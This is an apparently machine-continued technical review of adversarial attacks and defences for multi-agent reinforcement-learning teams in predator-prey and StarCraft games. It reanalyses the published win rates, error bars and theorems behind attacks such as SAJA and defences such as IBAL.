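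The critic term may be weak partly because SAJA evaluates the critic at the false state, although the environment moves from the true one. The attacker can therefore lower the critic's estimate without changing what the agents do, for instance by making the prey look further away. Zhang and colleagues found the same mistake in an earlier attack on single agents. Their corrected version, which evaluated the critic at the true state and changed only the action, was more successful.

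The flaw could still matter even though the critic has a small weight. The policies squash their outputs into the range from −1 to 1, so when an action is near either limit, small changes in the observation barely affect it and the distance term has almost no gradient. Each step of the search uses only the sign of the total gradient, so even a tiny contribution from the critic could decide the step's direction.

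### What the proofs leave out

Guo, Liu and Zhou offer a theorem to justify looking only one step ahead. Under this theorem, SAJA comes within 2ε/(1 − γ) of the best possible attack, where ε is the critic's largest error and γ is the discount factor. Their experiments use γ = 0.85, which makes the limit about 13.3ε. An accurate critic would therefore guarantee a nearly optimal attack.

The proof reaches this limit by dropping a term. It replaces the value of the game under attack with its value without an attack, which introduces an error proportional to the difference between them. Guo, Liu and Zhou ignore this error as "higher-order", but the difference is the damage that SAJA does, and there is no reason for it to be negligible.

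Restoring the term is straightforward, although the result is original analysis and not in the paper. If D is the largest loss of value that SAJA causes from any state, the limit becomes

(2ε + 2γD)/(1 − γ) ≈ 13.3ε + 11.3D

Even with a perfect critic, the corrected limit therefore allows the best attack to do about 12 times as much damage as SAJA. The proof also treats the critic's estimate at the false state as if it described the true state. It assumes that the attack minimises the critic's estimate over both perturbations together, but SAJA handles them one after the other and mostly maximises distance.

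A second theorem extends the 2020 bound on state attacks to teams. It limits the loss of value to a constant times the square root of how much the agents' action distributions change, summed over the agents. Guo, Liu and Zhou present it as support for pushing actions as far as possible from the clean ones, but it can't support that, because an upper bound shows that small changes in behaviour do limited damage, not that large changes do a lot.

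The policies in these experiments are also deterministic, which creates a problem for the theorem. The theorem measures change by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite for two deterministic policies that choose different actions, so the bound is infinite too. Zhang and colleagues had avoided a similar problem by adding a small amount of random noise to the policy before comparing distributions. SAJA can still work despite these problems, but its strength has to be judged from experiments.

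### The teams and their scores

The experiments used two predator-prey games with moving particles, one with three agents chasing one prey and one with six agents chasing two. Guo, Liu and Zhou trained teams with MADDPG and with FACMAC. FACMAC combines the agents' individual value estimates into one team value, much as QMIX does, but handles continuous actions. They ran every test with five random seeds, for 500 episodes each.

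The experiment compared SAJA with its state phase alone, its action phase alone, and random noise of the same size. The random noise moved every number up or down at random by the full budget. The table gives the average return with three victims.

| Team | No attack | Noise on both channels | State attack | Action attack | SAJA | Loss to SAJA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Three agents** | | | | | | |
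| MADDPG, undefended | 134.59 | 128.08 | 131.78 | 129.74 | 127.26 | 5.4% |
| MADDPG with PAAD | 140.36 | 135.53 | 135.67 | 133.05 | 130.69 | 6.9% |
| MADDPG with ATLA | 122.34 | 120.07 | 119.83 | 114.99 | 113.83 | 7.0% |
| M3DDPG | 136.30 | 129.78 | 136.52 | 129.45 | 127.37 | 6.6% |
| FACMAC, undefended | 194.66 | 177.22 | 189.20 | 179.34 | 175.38 | 9.9% |
| **Six agents** | | | | | | |
| FACMAC, undefended | 311.55 | 304.42 | 306.98 | 301.19 | 296.57 | 4.8% |
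| FACMAC with PAAD | 314.36 | 299.58 | 306.91 | 307.88 | 299.25 | 4.8% |
| FACMAC with ATLA | 316.32 | 311.09 | 313.40 | 311.63 | 306.21 | 3.2% |

The table omits the six-agent MADDPG team, which had barely learned the task. SAJA did the most damage to the three-agent FACMAC team, but the study includes no defended version of that team. It doesn't test M3DDPG with six agents either.

Guo, Liu and Zhou write in their abstract that "existing state or action defense methods cannot defend" against SAJA. *Learning to Balance Mixed Adversarial Attacks for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a single-agent study, similarly found that agents trained against one type of attack were still highly vulnerable when an adversary disturbed both their observations and their actions. In the predator-prey results, however, the claim that existing defences fail against SAJA depends on differences of one or two points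 between teams.

### Did the defended teams really lose more?

The calculations from here on are this report's own analysis of the published averages. Episode returns in the three-agent game had a standard deviation of about 70, so an average over 2,500 episodes has a standard error of about 70/√2,500 = 1.4. A team's loss is the difference between two such averages, so its standard error is about 2.0. The difference between two teams' losses involves four averages, so its standard error is about 2.8.

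The paper is slightly unclear about whether the figure after each average is a variance, as the text suggests, or a standard deviation, as the table captions say. The scatter in the results fits standard deviations. For example, small random changes to one agent's actions appeared to raise the six-agent ATLA team's return by 3.34, a change that would be ordinary if the standard deviation is about 100 but very improbable if it is about 10.

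The undefended MADDPG team lost 7.33 points to SAJA, which is well beyond chance. The defended teams lost a little more:

| Defence | Loss to SAJA | Extra loss compared with undefended | 95% interval for the extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAAD | 9.67 | 2.34 | −3.3 to 8.0 |
| ATLA | 8.51 | 1.18 | −4.3 to 6.7 |
| M3DDPG | 8.93 | 1.60 | −3.9 to 7.1 |

All three intervals include zero, but they also include a sizeable benefit, since an extra loss of −3.3 would mean that PAAD had prevented almost half of the damage. A defence would have had to prevent about three quarters of the undefended team's loss for the difference to be distinguishable from noise. If the attacked and unattacked episodes began from the same positions, a paired comparison could be more precise, but the paper doesn't report one.

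Guo, Liu and Zhou tested each three-agent defence with one, two and three victims, and in all nine cases the percentage loss was larger than for the undefended team. This is weaker evidence than nine independent results would be, because all nine comparisons depend on the same undefended score of 134.59. If that average happened to be two points too low, every defence would look worse than it was. Averaged over the nine cases, the defended teams lost 1.9 points more, with a standard error of about 1.9.

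PAAD's higher return under attack doesn't settle the matter either. It beat the undefended team by 3.43 points with a standard error of 2.0, which is suggestive but could be chance. Without an attack, its lead was larger, at 5.77 points, so PAAD seems to have made the team better overall rather than less vulnerable to SAJA. Guo, Liu and Zhou trained it for 4 million steps and the undefended team for 2 million, so the improvement may come from the extra training.

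M3DDPG and the undefended team each trained for 2 million steps and scored almost the same under attack, 127.37 and 127.26 respectively. ATLA trained for 4 million steps but still scored 13 points worse.

With six agents, ATLA went from worst to best. Its team scored 306.21 under SAJA, 9.64 points more than the undefended team, with a standard error of 2.9. This is the clearest advantage for any defence in the study. PAAD's team scored 2.68 points more than the undefended team, a difference small enough to be noise.

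ATLA may work better with FACMAC than with MADDPG, or the longer training may have helped more in the harder game. The difference may also be due to luck in training. The five runs are repeated tests, and Guo, Liu and Zhou seem to have trained only one team for each setting, so the standard errors don't include variation between training runs. That variation can be large. Zhang and colleagues trained their agents at least 11 times per setting, and at least 15 times for one algorithm, because single runs were unreliable.

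### Can a defence sharpen the attacker's gradients?

Guo, Liu and Zhou suggest that a well-trained defence can make a team more vulnerable to SAJA. They argue that adversarial training gives the policy and the critic more accurate gradients, which SAJA uses to find more harmful perturbations. Their evidence is that the three defended MADDPG teams lost little to random noise in their observations but lost more to SAJA than the undefended team did.

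The six-agent teams showed this pattern less clearly. Guo, Liu and Zhou explain that random noise hurt these teams significantly, which suggests that the teams' adversarial training was inadequate. They add that SAJA hurt these teams less than the undefended team.

The paper's explanation treats similar losses differently. With three victims, random noise in the observations reduced the three-agent M3DDPG team's return by 3.1%, which the paper counts as slight. The same noise reduced the six-agent ATLA team's return by 3.1% and the six-agent PAAD team's by 2.7%, which it counts as significant. The six-agent defended teams also did not always lose less than the undefended team under SAJA. With three victims, PAAD's team lost 15.11 points and the undefended team lost 14.98. With one victim, both defended teams lost slightly more than the undefended one.

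The idea is reasonable, because an attack that follows a critic's gradient fails if the critic is poor, as Zhang and colleagues point out. But Guo, Liu and Zhou didn't measure how accurate the gradients were in any of their teams. Doing so would be the natural way to check the claim, since the extra losses are too small to establish that the effect is real.

Even if the gradients were sharper, that wouldn't make the defended teams more vulnerable. SAJA might just have found more of their weaknesses and missed more of the undefended team's. In 2020 tests by Zhang and colleagues, an attack using the critic from training left the undefended walker with an average reward of 4,589, almost the same as without an attack, so anyone who tried only that attack would have thought the robot was robust. A second attack, using a new critic trained specifically for the purpose, cut the average reward to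 914.

That first attack looked for false observations to which the critic gave a low value, regardless of what the robot would then do. SAJA's critic term partly shares this fault, so SAJA may miss weaknesses in the undefended chasers. If it does, the difference between their loss and the defended teams' losses is little evidence of which team is safer.

### Did the defences work on their own channels?

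Protection can carry over to combined attacks only if the defence works against a state or action attack alone. The separate attacks test whether it does. The table shows how many points each team lost with three victims, along with the sum of the two separate losses for later comparison.

| Team | State attack | Action attack | Sum | SAJA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Three agents** | | | | |
| MADDPG, undefended | 2.81 | 4.85 | 7.66 | 7.33 |
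| MADDPG with PAAD | 4.69 | 7.31 | 12.00 | 9.67 |
| MADDPG with ATLA | 2.51 | 7.35 | 9.86 | 8.51 |
| M3DDPG | −0.22 | 6.85 | 6.63 | 8.93 |
| FACMAC, undefended | 5.46 | 15.32 | 20.78 | 19.28 |
| **Six agents** | | | | |
| FACMAC, undefended | 4.57 | 10.36 | 14.93 | 14.98 |
| FACMAC with PAAD | 7.45 | 6.48 | 13.93 | 15.11 |
| FACMAC with ATLA | 2.92 | 4.69 | 7.61 | 10.11 |

Under the state attack, the three-agent PAAD team lost more than the undefended team (4.69 against 2.81) and the ATLA team lost about the same (2.51), although both had trained against false observations. Under the action attack, the team with M3DDPG, the action defence, lost more than the undefended team (6.85 against 4.85). These differences are all within the noise, so the defences may have helped a little or not at all. Because none of them had a measurable effect on its own channel, these results can't show whether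 protection transfers to another channel.

The results under random observation noise are weak evidence that the state defences helped. The undefended MADDPG team lost 5.50 points, PAAD's team lost 3.27 and ATLA's team lost 1.28. But the largest gap, 4.22 points between the undefended team and ATLA's, is only one and a half standard errors.

M3DDPG's poor performance is less surprising given how Guo, Liu and Zhou trained it. They perturbed actions by 0.001 times the critic's gradient, without first normalising the gradient as the original method does, so the size of the perturbation depended on the size of the gradient. The critic's estimate would have to change by 50 per unit of action for the training perturbation to reach 0.05, the size of the attack.

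All the teams trained with exploration noise, which can act as a mild action defence. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, so even the "undefended" MADDPG team had often practised with errors larger than SAJA's action budget. M3DDPG's perturbations are aimed in the worst direction, unlike random noise, but they may have been too small to teach the agents much more. Guo, Liu and Zhou also adapted M3DDPG to a shared critic, so that one perturbation shifts all the agents' actions at once when the critic updates. The experiment is therefore a weak test of M3DDPG as originally described.

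The paper doesn't give the size of the false observations used to train PAAD and ATLA. If it was much less than 0.02, these defences would also have been under-trained for this attack.

The six-agent results come closest to showing transfer. The undefended team lost 10.36 points to the action attack, while the teams with PAAD and ATLA, which had trained only against false observations, lost 6.48 and 4.69. However, the larger of these two differences from the undefended team is about 1.4 standard errors, and in the three-agent game the teams with these defences lost more to the action attack than the undefended team did.

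### A state attack weaker than noise

The state attack was surprisingly weak. Random noise in the observations did more damage than the gradient-based state attack in 22 of the 27 settings (nine teams, each with three different numbers of victims), including all 12 with undefended teams. With three victims, the undefended three-agent FACMAC team lost 14.08 points with noise and only 5.46 with the state attack. An effective attack should normally do at least as much damage as noise of the same size.

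Measurements of the agents' actions are consistent with this. Guo, Liu and Zhou measured the distance between the three-agent FACMAC team's executed actions and its clean actions over 12,500 time steps. The typical distance was smaller under the state attack than under random observation noise, although the attack is designed mainly to increase it.

In the 2020 tests, by contrast, the undefended walker scored 914 under the strongest attack and 4,480 under random noise. In the predator-prey chase, evaluating the critic at the false state may be part of the problem, or the search may be getting stuck where the policies hardly respond.

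The combined attack has the same weakness. Random noise on both channels took 6.51 points from the undefended MADDPG team with three victims, nearly as much as the 7.33 that SAJA took. Against the undefended three-agent FACMAC team, noise did 90% as much damage as SAJA. SAJA did clearly more damage than noise to the three-agent ATLA team (8.51 points against 2.27), but even that result doesn't show how much damage the strongest combined attack would do. The modest losses in this study are therefore no reason to think that either the defended or the undefended teams are safe.

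Guo, Liu and Zhou chose a simple attack so that the single and combined attacks could share one technique, and any difference would come from combining the attacks. This design is sensible for studying how the two channels interact, but it makes the study less useful as a test of the defences.

### Do the two attacks reinforce each other?

Guo, Liu and Zhou report a "synergy" between the two attacks, meaning that SAJA did more damage than either of its phases alone, as it did in 23 of the 27 settings. But SAJA has a larger overall budget than either phase, so some extra damage is to be expected.

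Results are mixed on the stricter test of whether SAJA's damage exceeds the sum of the losses from the state and action attacks alone. With three victims, the damage exceeded the sum for M3DDPG (8.93 against 6.63) and the six-agent ATLA team (10.11 against 7.61), but was smaller for the three-agent PAAD team (9.67 against 12.00) and the three-agent FACMAC team (19.28 against 20.78). Across all 27 settings, the damage exceeded the sum in 16 and fell short in 11, and was on average only 0.17 points larger.

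None of these differences stands out from the noise. The largest, a shortfall of 8.41 points for the six-agent PAAD team with two victims, is about twice its standard error, and chance alone would produce one or two differences of that size among 27. (One of the published figures may also be wrong, because the M3DDPG results for the state attack are identical with one and two victims, including the standard deviations.) The damage from the two attacks looks roughly additive at these small budgets.

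The budget experiment suggests the same. Guo, Liu and Zhou attacked every agent in the undefended three-agent FACMAC team, using state and action budgets that summed to 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 or 0.10. They divided each total in 11 ways, from all on actions to all on observations, which made 55 combinations.

Splitting the attack budget between observations and actions did more damage than using it all on actions. SAJA with 0.048 on observations and 0.012 on actions, a total of 0.06, did about as much damage as an action attack of 0.10. But no split attack did more damage than a state attack with a larger total. An even split of 0.03 and 0.03 did about as much damage as a state attack of 0.04, so putting the whole 0.06 into observations would presumably have done more. The advantage over action attacks could therefore come from the team's greater sensitivity to observation errors, without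 any interaction between the channels.

*Learning to Balance Mixed Adversarial Attacks for Robust Reinforcement Learning* finds that a simple adversary often fails to balance its two kinds of perturbation well. SAJA doesn't adjust this balance, since its budgets are fixed before the episode starts. An attacker who could move budget between the channels between steps might do more damage.

Guo, Liu and Zhou also argue that splitting the budget makes the attack harder to notice. In the even split, no number changes by more than 0.03, compared with 0.04 in the equally harmful state attack. But the split attack can alter 54 numbers per step, 48 in the observations and 6 in the actions, and a defender could look for errors in either place. The study didn't include a detector, so it doesn't show which attack would be easier to catch.

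## How did defended StarCraft teams fare, and did training on both channels help?

The attack did too little damage in predator-prey to show much difference between defences, but it did heavy damage in StarCraft. When Lee and colleagues attacked perception and action together, undefended StarCraft teams won 6% of their games. Teams with one of seven single-channel defences won between 4.5% and 14.3%, and teams trained against attacks on both channels won 86%.

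The last figure belongs to interaction-breaking adversarial learning (IBAL), a defence presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. The gap is far too large to be chance, but it is hard to say how much of it comes from training on both channels, because the attack was much more severe than those the other teams had trained on, and the IBAL team had trained against it. Under a milder combined attack in the same study, all seven single-channel defences helped.

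### How the attack splits a team

The attacker divides the agents at random into a small group, G1, and a larger group, G2, and then tries to stop the groups from influencing each other. Lee and colleagues measure influence with mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | Y, Z)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and Z is whatever is already known. Suppose a teammate is equally likely to move left or right. The mutual information is one bit if an agent's next observation always reveals which way the teammate went, and zero if the teammate is out of sight.

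The influence of G2 on G1 splits into two parts, and the attack reduces each one separately:

- **Perception.** A network learns to predict an agent's next observation from its own action, a teammate's action and the history so far. If the prediction of some input gets worse when a random action replaces the teammate's real one, that input carries information about the teammate. The attacker sets the most informative inputs to zero. On the map with eight marines a side, these were the inputs that describe the other group, so the mask in effect makes teammates invisible.
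- **Action.** A second network predicts G2's actions from G1's. The attacker tries each action available to a victim and picks the one that is least informative about what G2 is doing. In the paper's examples this is usually a retreat. A marine walks away from the fight, or the medic leaves the soldiers it should be healing.

Some of the theory behind these choices is flawed. Knowing more can raise mutual information, but Lee and colleagues assume it can only lower it when they justify scoring inputs one at a time. For example, if a lamp is lit only when two switches are in different positions, you can't predict the lamp from one switch alone, but you can if you also know the position of the other. In the action part, agents that choose separately are independent once every agent's history is known, so the mutual information between their actions, given those histories, should be exactly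 zero. The scores that favour a retreat presumably reflect whatever the network fails to infer from the histories.

The attack clearly works, so these gaps mainly affect how to interpret it. In practice it hides teammates and makes units retreat, but it never searches for the most harmful option because none of its scores measure lost reward.

IBAL trains a team against this attack as follows:

1. At the start of each game, draw the size of G1 from zero up to a maximum K, which is at most half of the team. Then draw its members.
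2. Hide the groups from each other by masking observations on both sides.
3. Let the agents choose their actions from the masked observations.
4. With some probability, replace the actions of everyone in G1 with the least informative ones.
5. Update the team with QMIX, and update the two prediction networks.
6. Once the team wins at least 80% of its games, raise the upper limit on the replacement probability by a tenth.

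The replacement probability is at least 1/K. On three of the six StarCraft maps K is 1, so the probability is always 1 and the last step has no effect. On those maps, the attacker fully controls one unit in half of the training games and does not attack in the other half.

### What the theorem guarantees

Lee and colleagues support this training with a theorem about their model of combined attacks, the joint-adversarial Dec-POMDP. For any fixed pair of attackers, one on observations and one on actions, there is an altered game without an attacker in which every team policy has exactly the same expected return. The proof builds the altered game in stages:

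1. Make the false observations part of the game's own rule for what agents observe.
2. Make the replacement of actions part of the rules for how the world changes and what reward the team receives.
3. Add the executed action to the state, so that the reward can depend on it.
4. Show that a team's value under attack and its value in the altered game satisfy the same Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The equation has only one solution, so the two values are equal.

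The published transition rule has a small error. It updates the environment using the action the agents chose instead of the action executed after the attack. Correcting this does not change the result.

An ordinary algorithm such as QMIX can therefore train the team without treating the attacker as an opponent. The theorem doesn't show that the resulting team will withstand other attackers, because each attacker creates its own altered game, and the best policy for one can be a poor policy for another. Suppose an attacker always lowers a chaser's force by 0.05. The chaser learns to push 0.05 harder to cancel the attack. If a new attacker raises the force by 0.05 instead, the chaser is off by 0.10, twice as much as if it had never trained against an attack.

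IBAL doesn't quite meet the theorem's condition either, because its attacker changes during training as the prediction networks learn and the replacement probability rises. The theorem also doesn't favour training on two channels, because it holds equally for an attacker that doesn't alter observations. Yuan and colleagues proved that version in 2023, and *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses it to justify WALL.

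### Nine kinds of training against five attacks

Lee and colleagues compared nine ways of training a QMIX team. All nine started from a team with 1 million steps of ordinary training and continued for 10 million more, so their training times were equal, unlike those in the predator-prey study. Besides the named defences, they trained one team with random noise in its observations and another with random actions.

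The table averages the published win rates over the six maps. The random attack adds noise to one agent's observation at every step and, 30% of the time, forces a random action on one agent. FGSM changes each input to one agent by 0.1. EGA and Wolfpack replace actions.

| Training | Channel in training | No attack | Random (both) | FGSM (perception) | EGA (action) | Wolfpack (action) | Interaction-breaking (both) |
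|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | none | 97.2% | 71.7% | 73.9% | 68.1% | 40.3% | 5.9% |
| Random noise | perception | 97.5% | 80.4% | 87.0% | 72.6% | 55.2% | 5.0% |
| FGSM | perception | 97.4% | 84.2% | 97.1% | 71.0% | 61.0% | 9.2% |
| ATLA | perception | 96.5% | 81.4% | 91.5% | 68.5% | 63.3% | 11.1% |
| ERNIE | perception | 97.1% | 81.1% | 85.5% | 72.1% | 54.7% | 7.1% |
| Random actions | action | 97.3% | 77.5% | 78.6% | 80.8% | 59.6% | 4.5% |
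| ROMANCE | action | 97.6% | 82.8% | 84.3% | 88.7% | 63.8% | 13.5% |
| WALL | action | 97.7% | 85.3% | 88.8% | 91.7% | 92.0% | 14.3% |
| IBAL | both | 99.3% | 89.1% | 93.4% | 93.5% | 85.8% | 86.2% |

Lee and colleagues write that each figure averages five training runs, but many entries look like averages of three. A mean of 1.0% with a standard deviation of 1.80, for example, is exactly what three runs of 32 games would give if one run had a single win and the others had none. Assuming three runs throughout, the standard error of the difference between two six-map averages is typically 2 to 4 percentage points.

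At least one of the published averages across attacks is also wrong. ROMANCE's published average on the map with ten units a side is 62.9%, but its six entries average 71.3%. The table above uses the individual entries.

Under the interaction-breaking attack, ROMANCE and WALL teams had win rates about 8 percentage points higher than undefended teams, but they still lost 86% of their games. The improvement is probably real, so both defences protected against a combined attack if any improvement counts as protection. The state defences raised the win rate by 1 to 5 points, and the two kinds of random training did not raise it.

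The attack is so strong that little more than that can be concluded. Undefended teams won no games on two of the maps, and a defence that halved the harm might still leave a team too weak to win. Win rates would not show this partial improvement, because they count narrow and heavy defeats the same.

### How single-channel defences did against random combined noise

The random attack is a more sensitive test because the undefended team lost 25.5 points under it, enough for a defence to show an effect. The seven single-channel defences reduced that loss by between 22% (random actions) and 51% (WALL). IBAL reduced it by 60%, so its advantage over WALL was modest here.

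Two teams provide something close to a controlled experiment, because each trained on only one half of the random attack, at full strength. Training with the attack's observation noise raised the win rate under the combined attack from 71.7% to 80.4%, with gains on all six maps. Training with its random actions raised the win rate to 77.5%, with gains on five maps. Both overall gains exceed three standard errors.

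Defending one channel thus helped against noise on both, but Lee and colleagues didn't train a team on both halves of the random attack, so it is unclear how much better such a team would have done. They also didn't test the teams against each half alone.

Averages across maps can hide poor results on the smallest map, where each side has three marines. Every team did badly there under random noise. The undefended team won 45% of games, WALL's team 48% and IBAL's 62%. Losing one marine's action even briefly does a lot of harm to a team of three, and training could do little to make up for it.

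### Protection that crossed from one channel to the other

The grid also contains the most extensive cross-channel tests yet published for teams. FGSM training, which corrupts only observations, raised the win rate under Wolfpack's action attack from 40.3% to 61.0%. The gain appeared on every map and is about six standard errors. WALL, which trains only on corrupted actions, raised the win rate under FGSM's observation attack from 73.9% to 88.8%. It improved on every map except the one with three marines a side, where it did slightly worse than no defence.

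The state defences hardly helped under EGA, which also attacks actions. FGSM training gained 2.9 points and ATLA 0.4, both well within the noise. On the three-marine map, all three state defences named in the table had win rates under EGA that were 17 to 21 points below the undefended team's.

Action defences did somewhat better than state defences against attacks on the other channel. The action defences WALL and ROMANCE reduced the loss from FGSM, a state attack, by 62% and 43%. The state defences (FGSM training, ATLA and ERNIE) reduced the loss from two action attacks, by 25% to 42% for Wolfpack and by at most 14% for EGA. This fits the argument that state attacks do harm by changing agents' actions. However, FGSM is also the mildest single-channel attack in the table, and mild attacks are easier to withstand on any channel.

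Much of the benefit may not depend on which channel is disrupted in training. Under Wolfpack, ROMANCE's team, which had trained on action attacks, won 63.8% of games, and ATLA's, which hadn't, won 63.3%. Training with random actions gave 59.6%. Any regular disruption during training may teach a team not to rely on everyone being in the right place, which would help against almost any attack. Among the single-channel defences, only WALL, which had trained on Wolfpack itself, did much better.

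### Why IBAL's 86% is hard to interpret

Besides training on both channels, IBAL trained against a far stronger attack than the other defences did. At test time, Lee and colleagues set the replacement probability to 1/K, which they describe as attacking one agent per step on average, or about 60 altered actions in a 60-step game. The random attack would replace about 18 actions in such a game. ROMANCE's attackers were limited to between four and eight in their original tests, and Wolfpack was limited to 26 on the ten-unit map.

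On the three maps with K = 1, the attacker controls one unit for the whole game. Unlike training, the test must always include a victim, because the undefended marines lost every game under attack but won 96% of games without an attack. ROMANCE and WALL had never trained for a permanent loss of control.

The perception attack is large too. With G1 at its maximum size, the mask removes between a quarter and two fifths of each victim's inputs, including 10 out of 30 on the three-marine map. FGSM and ATLA training add small errors to one agent's observation at a time, and these rarely hide a teammate completely.

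IBAL also had an advantage because the test attack used the same method as its training attack, with different random seeds. Defences usually do best against the attack they were trained on, as WALL does against Wolfpack. On the three attacks that neither IBAL nor WALL had trained on (random noise, FGSM and EGA), IBAL averaged 92.0% and WALL averaged 88.6%. IBAL's lead was therefore 3.4 points on these attacks, compared with 72 points on its own.

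That smaller lead is still evidence for IBAL. It beat ROMANCE under EGA, the attack ROMANCE was built to resist, and came within four points of FGSM training under FGSM. Under Wolfpack, it averaged six points below WALL and had lower win rates on four of the six maps. Lee and colleagues' claim that IBAL "consistently outperforms" earlier methods is therefore too strong, but IBAL was the only defence in the table that did well in every column.

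These results don't show whether training on the second channel was responsible for IBAL's performance. A team trained only on the action half of the interaction-breaking attack would also have faced 60 altered actions per game, and might have done as well. The grid has no column for either half of the attack alone, so we also can't tell which half defeats the other defences. WALL, for example, may fail because it can't cope with hidden teammates, which is a weakness on the channel it never trained on, or because the attacker takes over a unit permanently, which is a weakness on the one it did train on.

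### Playing with a unit missing

Lee and colleagues also ran tests without an attacker. They disabled one randomly chosen unit, which stood still for the whole game while the rest of the team saw and acted normally. The table compares these results with those of the interaction-breaking attack on the three maps where the attacker controls a single unit.

| Map | Undefended, unit disabled | Undefended, attacked | WALL, unit disabled | WALL, attacked | IBAL, unit disabled | IBAL, attacked |
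|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three marines a side | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25.0% | 78.3% |
| Three Stalkers against three Zealots | 5.2% | 6.2% | 37.5% | 26.2% | 93.5% | 91.7% |
| Two Stalkers and three Zealots a side | 0% | 3.1% | 7.3% | 13.5% | 81.7% | 78.7% |

On these maps, disabling one unit hurt the undefended team about as much as the full attack did, so the action half of the attack may explain most of the defeats, with the masked observations adding little. The pattern was different on the larger maps. On the ten-unit map, the undefended team won 51% of games with one unit disabled but none under the full attack, which takes over four units at a time on that map and hides the two groups from each other.

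With three marines a side, the IBAL team won 78% of games when the attacker controlled one of its marines but only 25% when that marine stood still. The team may have learned to exploit this attacker's behaviour, for instance by letting the retreating marine draw the enemy away. If so, it would win less often against an attacker that behaved differently.

Across all six maps, IBAL won 80% of games with one unit disabled. The undefended team won 25%, the three named state defences won between 27% and 33%, WALL won 38% and ROMANCE won 40%. IBAL had never trained with a disabled unit, so this result is better evidence of general robustness than its score against its own attack. In the individual games Lee and colleagues examined, marines with low health fell back while a healthier one held the front, and the survivors then concentrated their fire on one enemy.

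With two units disabled, no team could win on the four smaller maps. On the other two, IBAL won 71% and 58% of games, compared with 50% and 27% for WALL. When every unit started with 20% less health, IBAL's lead over WALL was smaller (55% against 47%), and WALL was slightly ahead on two of the six maps.

The disabled-unit results are biased in IBAL's favour because Lee and colleagues chose its main settings, such as K and the number of masked inputs, partly by how well the team did in these same tests.

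### Removing one channel from training

To test whether training on both channels helped, Lee and colleagues trained one version of IBAL without the observation attack and another without the action attack. Both versions did substantially worse than the full method, and the researchers conclude that both attacks are necessary in training.

This is the study's only experiment that compares training on one channel with training on both while keeping everything else the same. It is small, covering one map with eight marines a side, and its results appear only in a graph. More importantly, it tested how teams coped with a disabled unit. It shows that training with hidden teammates and altered actions together prepares a team for a missing member, but Lee and colleagues don't report how the two reduced versions fared under a combined attack, so those versions could have failed badly or done nearly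 as well as the full method.

The same graph includes one version that masked inputs at random and another that kept the replacement probability fixed at its minimum. Both did better than no defence but worse than IBAL, so some of the benefit comes from choosing which inputs to hide, in addition to attacking on both channels.

A further comparison changed the type of observation attack while keeping the action attack. Instead of setting the chosen inputs to zero, the attacker either added random noise to them or perturbed them with FGSM:

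| Observation attack in training | Eight marines a side | Ten units a side |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero (IBAL) | 88.4% | 88.7% |
| Random noise | 78.1% | 71.9% |
| FGSM | 38.5% | 77.6% |

All three teams trained against attacks on both channels, yet their win rates on the eight-marine map ranged from 38.5% to 88.4%. Training on both channels is evidently not enough if the attack used in training on one of them poorly matches the one used in testing.

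The paper labels these as results with one unit disabled. But IBAL's figures match its scores under the interaction-breaking attack (88.4% and 88.7%), not its scores with a disabled unit (87.0% and 92.7%). If the label is wrong, the team trained with zeroed inputs was the only one tested on the kind of false observation it had seen in training, so its lead is weaker evidence that masking helps in general.

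Stronger attacks during training helped only up to a point. Masking too many inputs or attacking too large a group of agents made the task so hard that the team learned less. With two Stalkers and three Zealots on each side, training worked best when attacks were limited to one agent, while the eight-marine team could train with attacks on up to four.

### Other games and another algorithm

Lee and colleagues repeated part of the comparison in three more settings, without ERNIE, ROMANCE or WALL. One is a food-collecting task on a grid with 5, 10 or 15 agents. Another is a version of StarCraft that randomises each side's units and starting positions. The last uses three of the original maps but trains the teams with MAPPO instead of QMIX. The table shows average success rates under the interaction-breaking attack.

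| Training | Food collecting | Randomised StarCraft | StarCraft with MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 52.7% | 9.2% | 6.9% |
| Random noise | 56.3% | 16.6% | 14.5% |
| Random actions | 58.7% | 21.2% | 14.7% |
| FGSM | 66.0% | 17.2% | 28.6% |
| ATLA | 57.0% | 14.0% | 15.1% |
| IBAL | 87.0% | 44.1% | 95.9% |

The food task is the most informative, because undefended teams still succeed about half as often under attack as they do without it. FGSM training reduced the loss from the combined attack by 39%, although it had prepared the agents only for small errors in their observations. Under MAPPO, it raised the win rate on one map from 11% to 45%. A state defence can therefore give real protection against a strong combined attack, at least when the attack doesn't eliminate nearly all of the team's successes. IBAL protected its teams much better in all three settings, but it again had the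 advantage of facing a familiar attack.

In randomised StarCraft, IBAL also won more games without an attack (69% against 54% for the undefended team), so some of its lead under attack reflects better play in general. The spreads in the MAPPO results are consistent with only two training runs per setting, so the smaller differences in that column are unreliable.

### What training on both channels cost

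IBAL didn't make teams worse at the game. Its 99.3% win rate without an attack was the highest of the nine on the original maps. Training on a single graphics card averaged 55 hours and 42 minutes across four maps, 18% longer than for an undefended team. ATLA, ROMANCE and WALL all took at least 100 hours because they train a separate attacker or a model that predicts the course of the game. IBAL uses only two prediction networks and scores the inputs only occasionally.

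The drawback of this saving is that IBAL's attacker never learns from the team's defeats, so it doesn't look for new weaknesses as the team improves. Lee and colleagues also didn't train a fresh attacker to make the finished IBAL team lose.

### Other recent defences

GRAD, a defence for single robots by Liang and colleagues, is the natural comparison because one version was trained against state and action attacks together. Its theorem is stronger than IBAL's because it concerns an attacker that adapts. Under the theorem, training converges to an approximate equilibrium, where neither side could gain much by changing its strategy. But the theorem covers only games of limited length with a fixed number of discrete actions, and the robots in GRAD's tests had continuous actions.

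Most recent defences for teams still address only one channel. Ahmed's path-finding method from May 2026 trains on corrupted observations. *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging* (2025) does the same for automated vehicles joining a motorway, where a learned attacker injects faults into what they perceive. A network with a memory of past observations helps each vehicle detect the faults and estimate the true values. After training, the vehicles' policies stay fixed while the attacker trains again to exploit them, a step missing from IBAL's tests. The paper reports performance close to the fault-free level even when the faults are adversarial.

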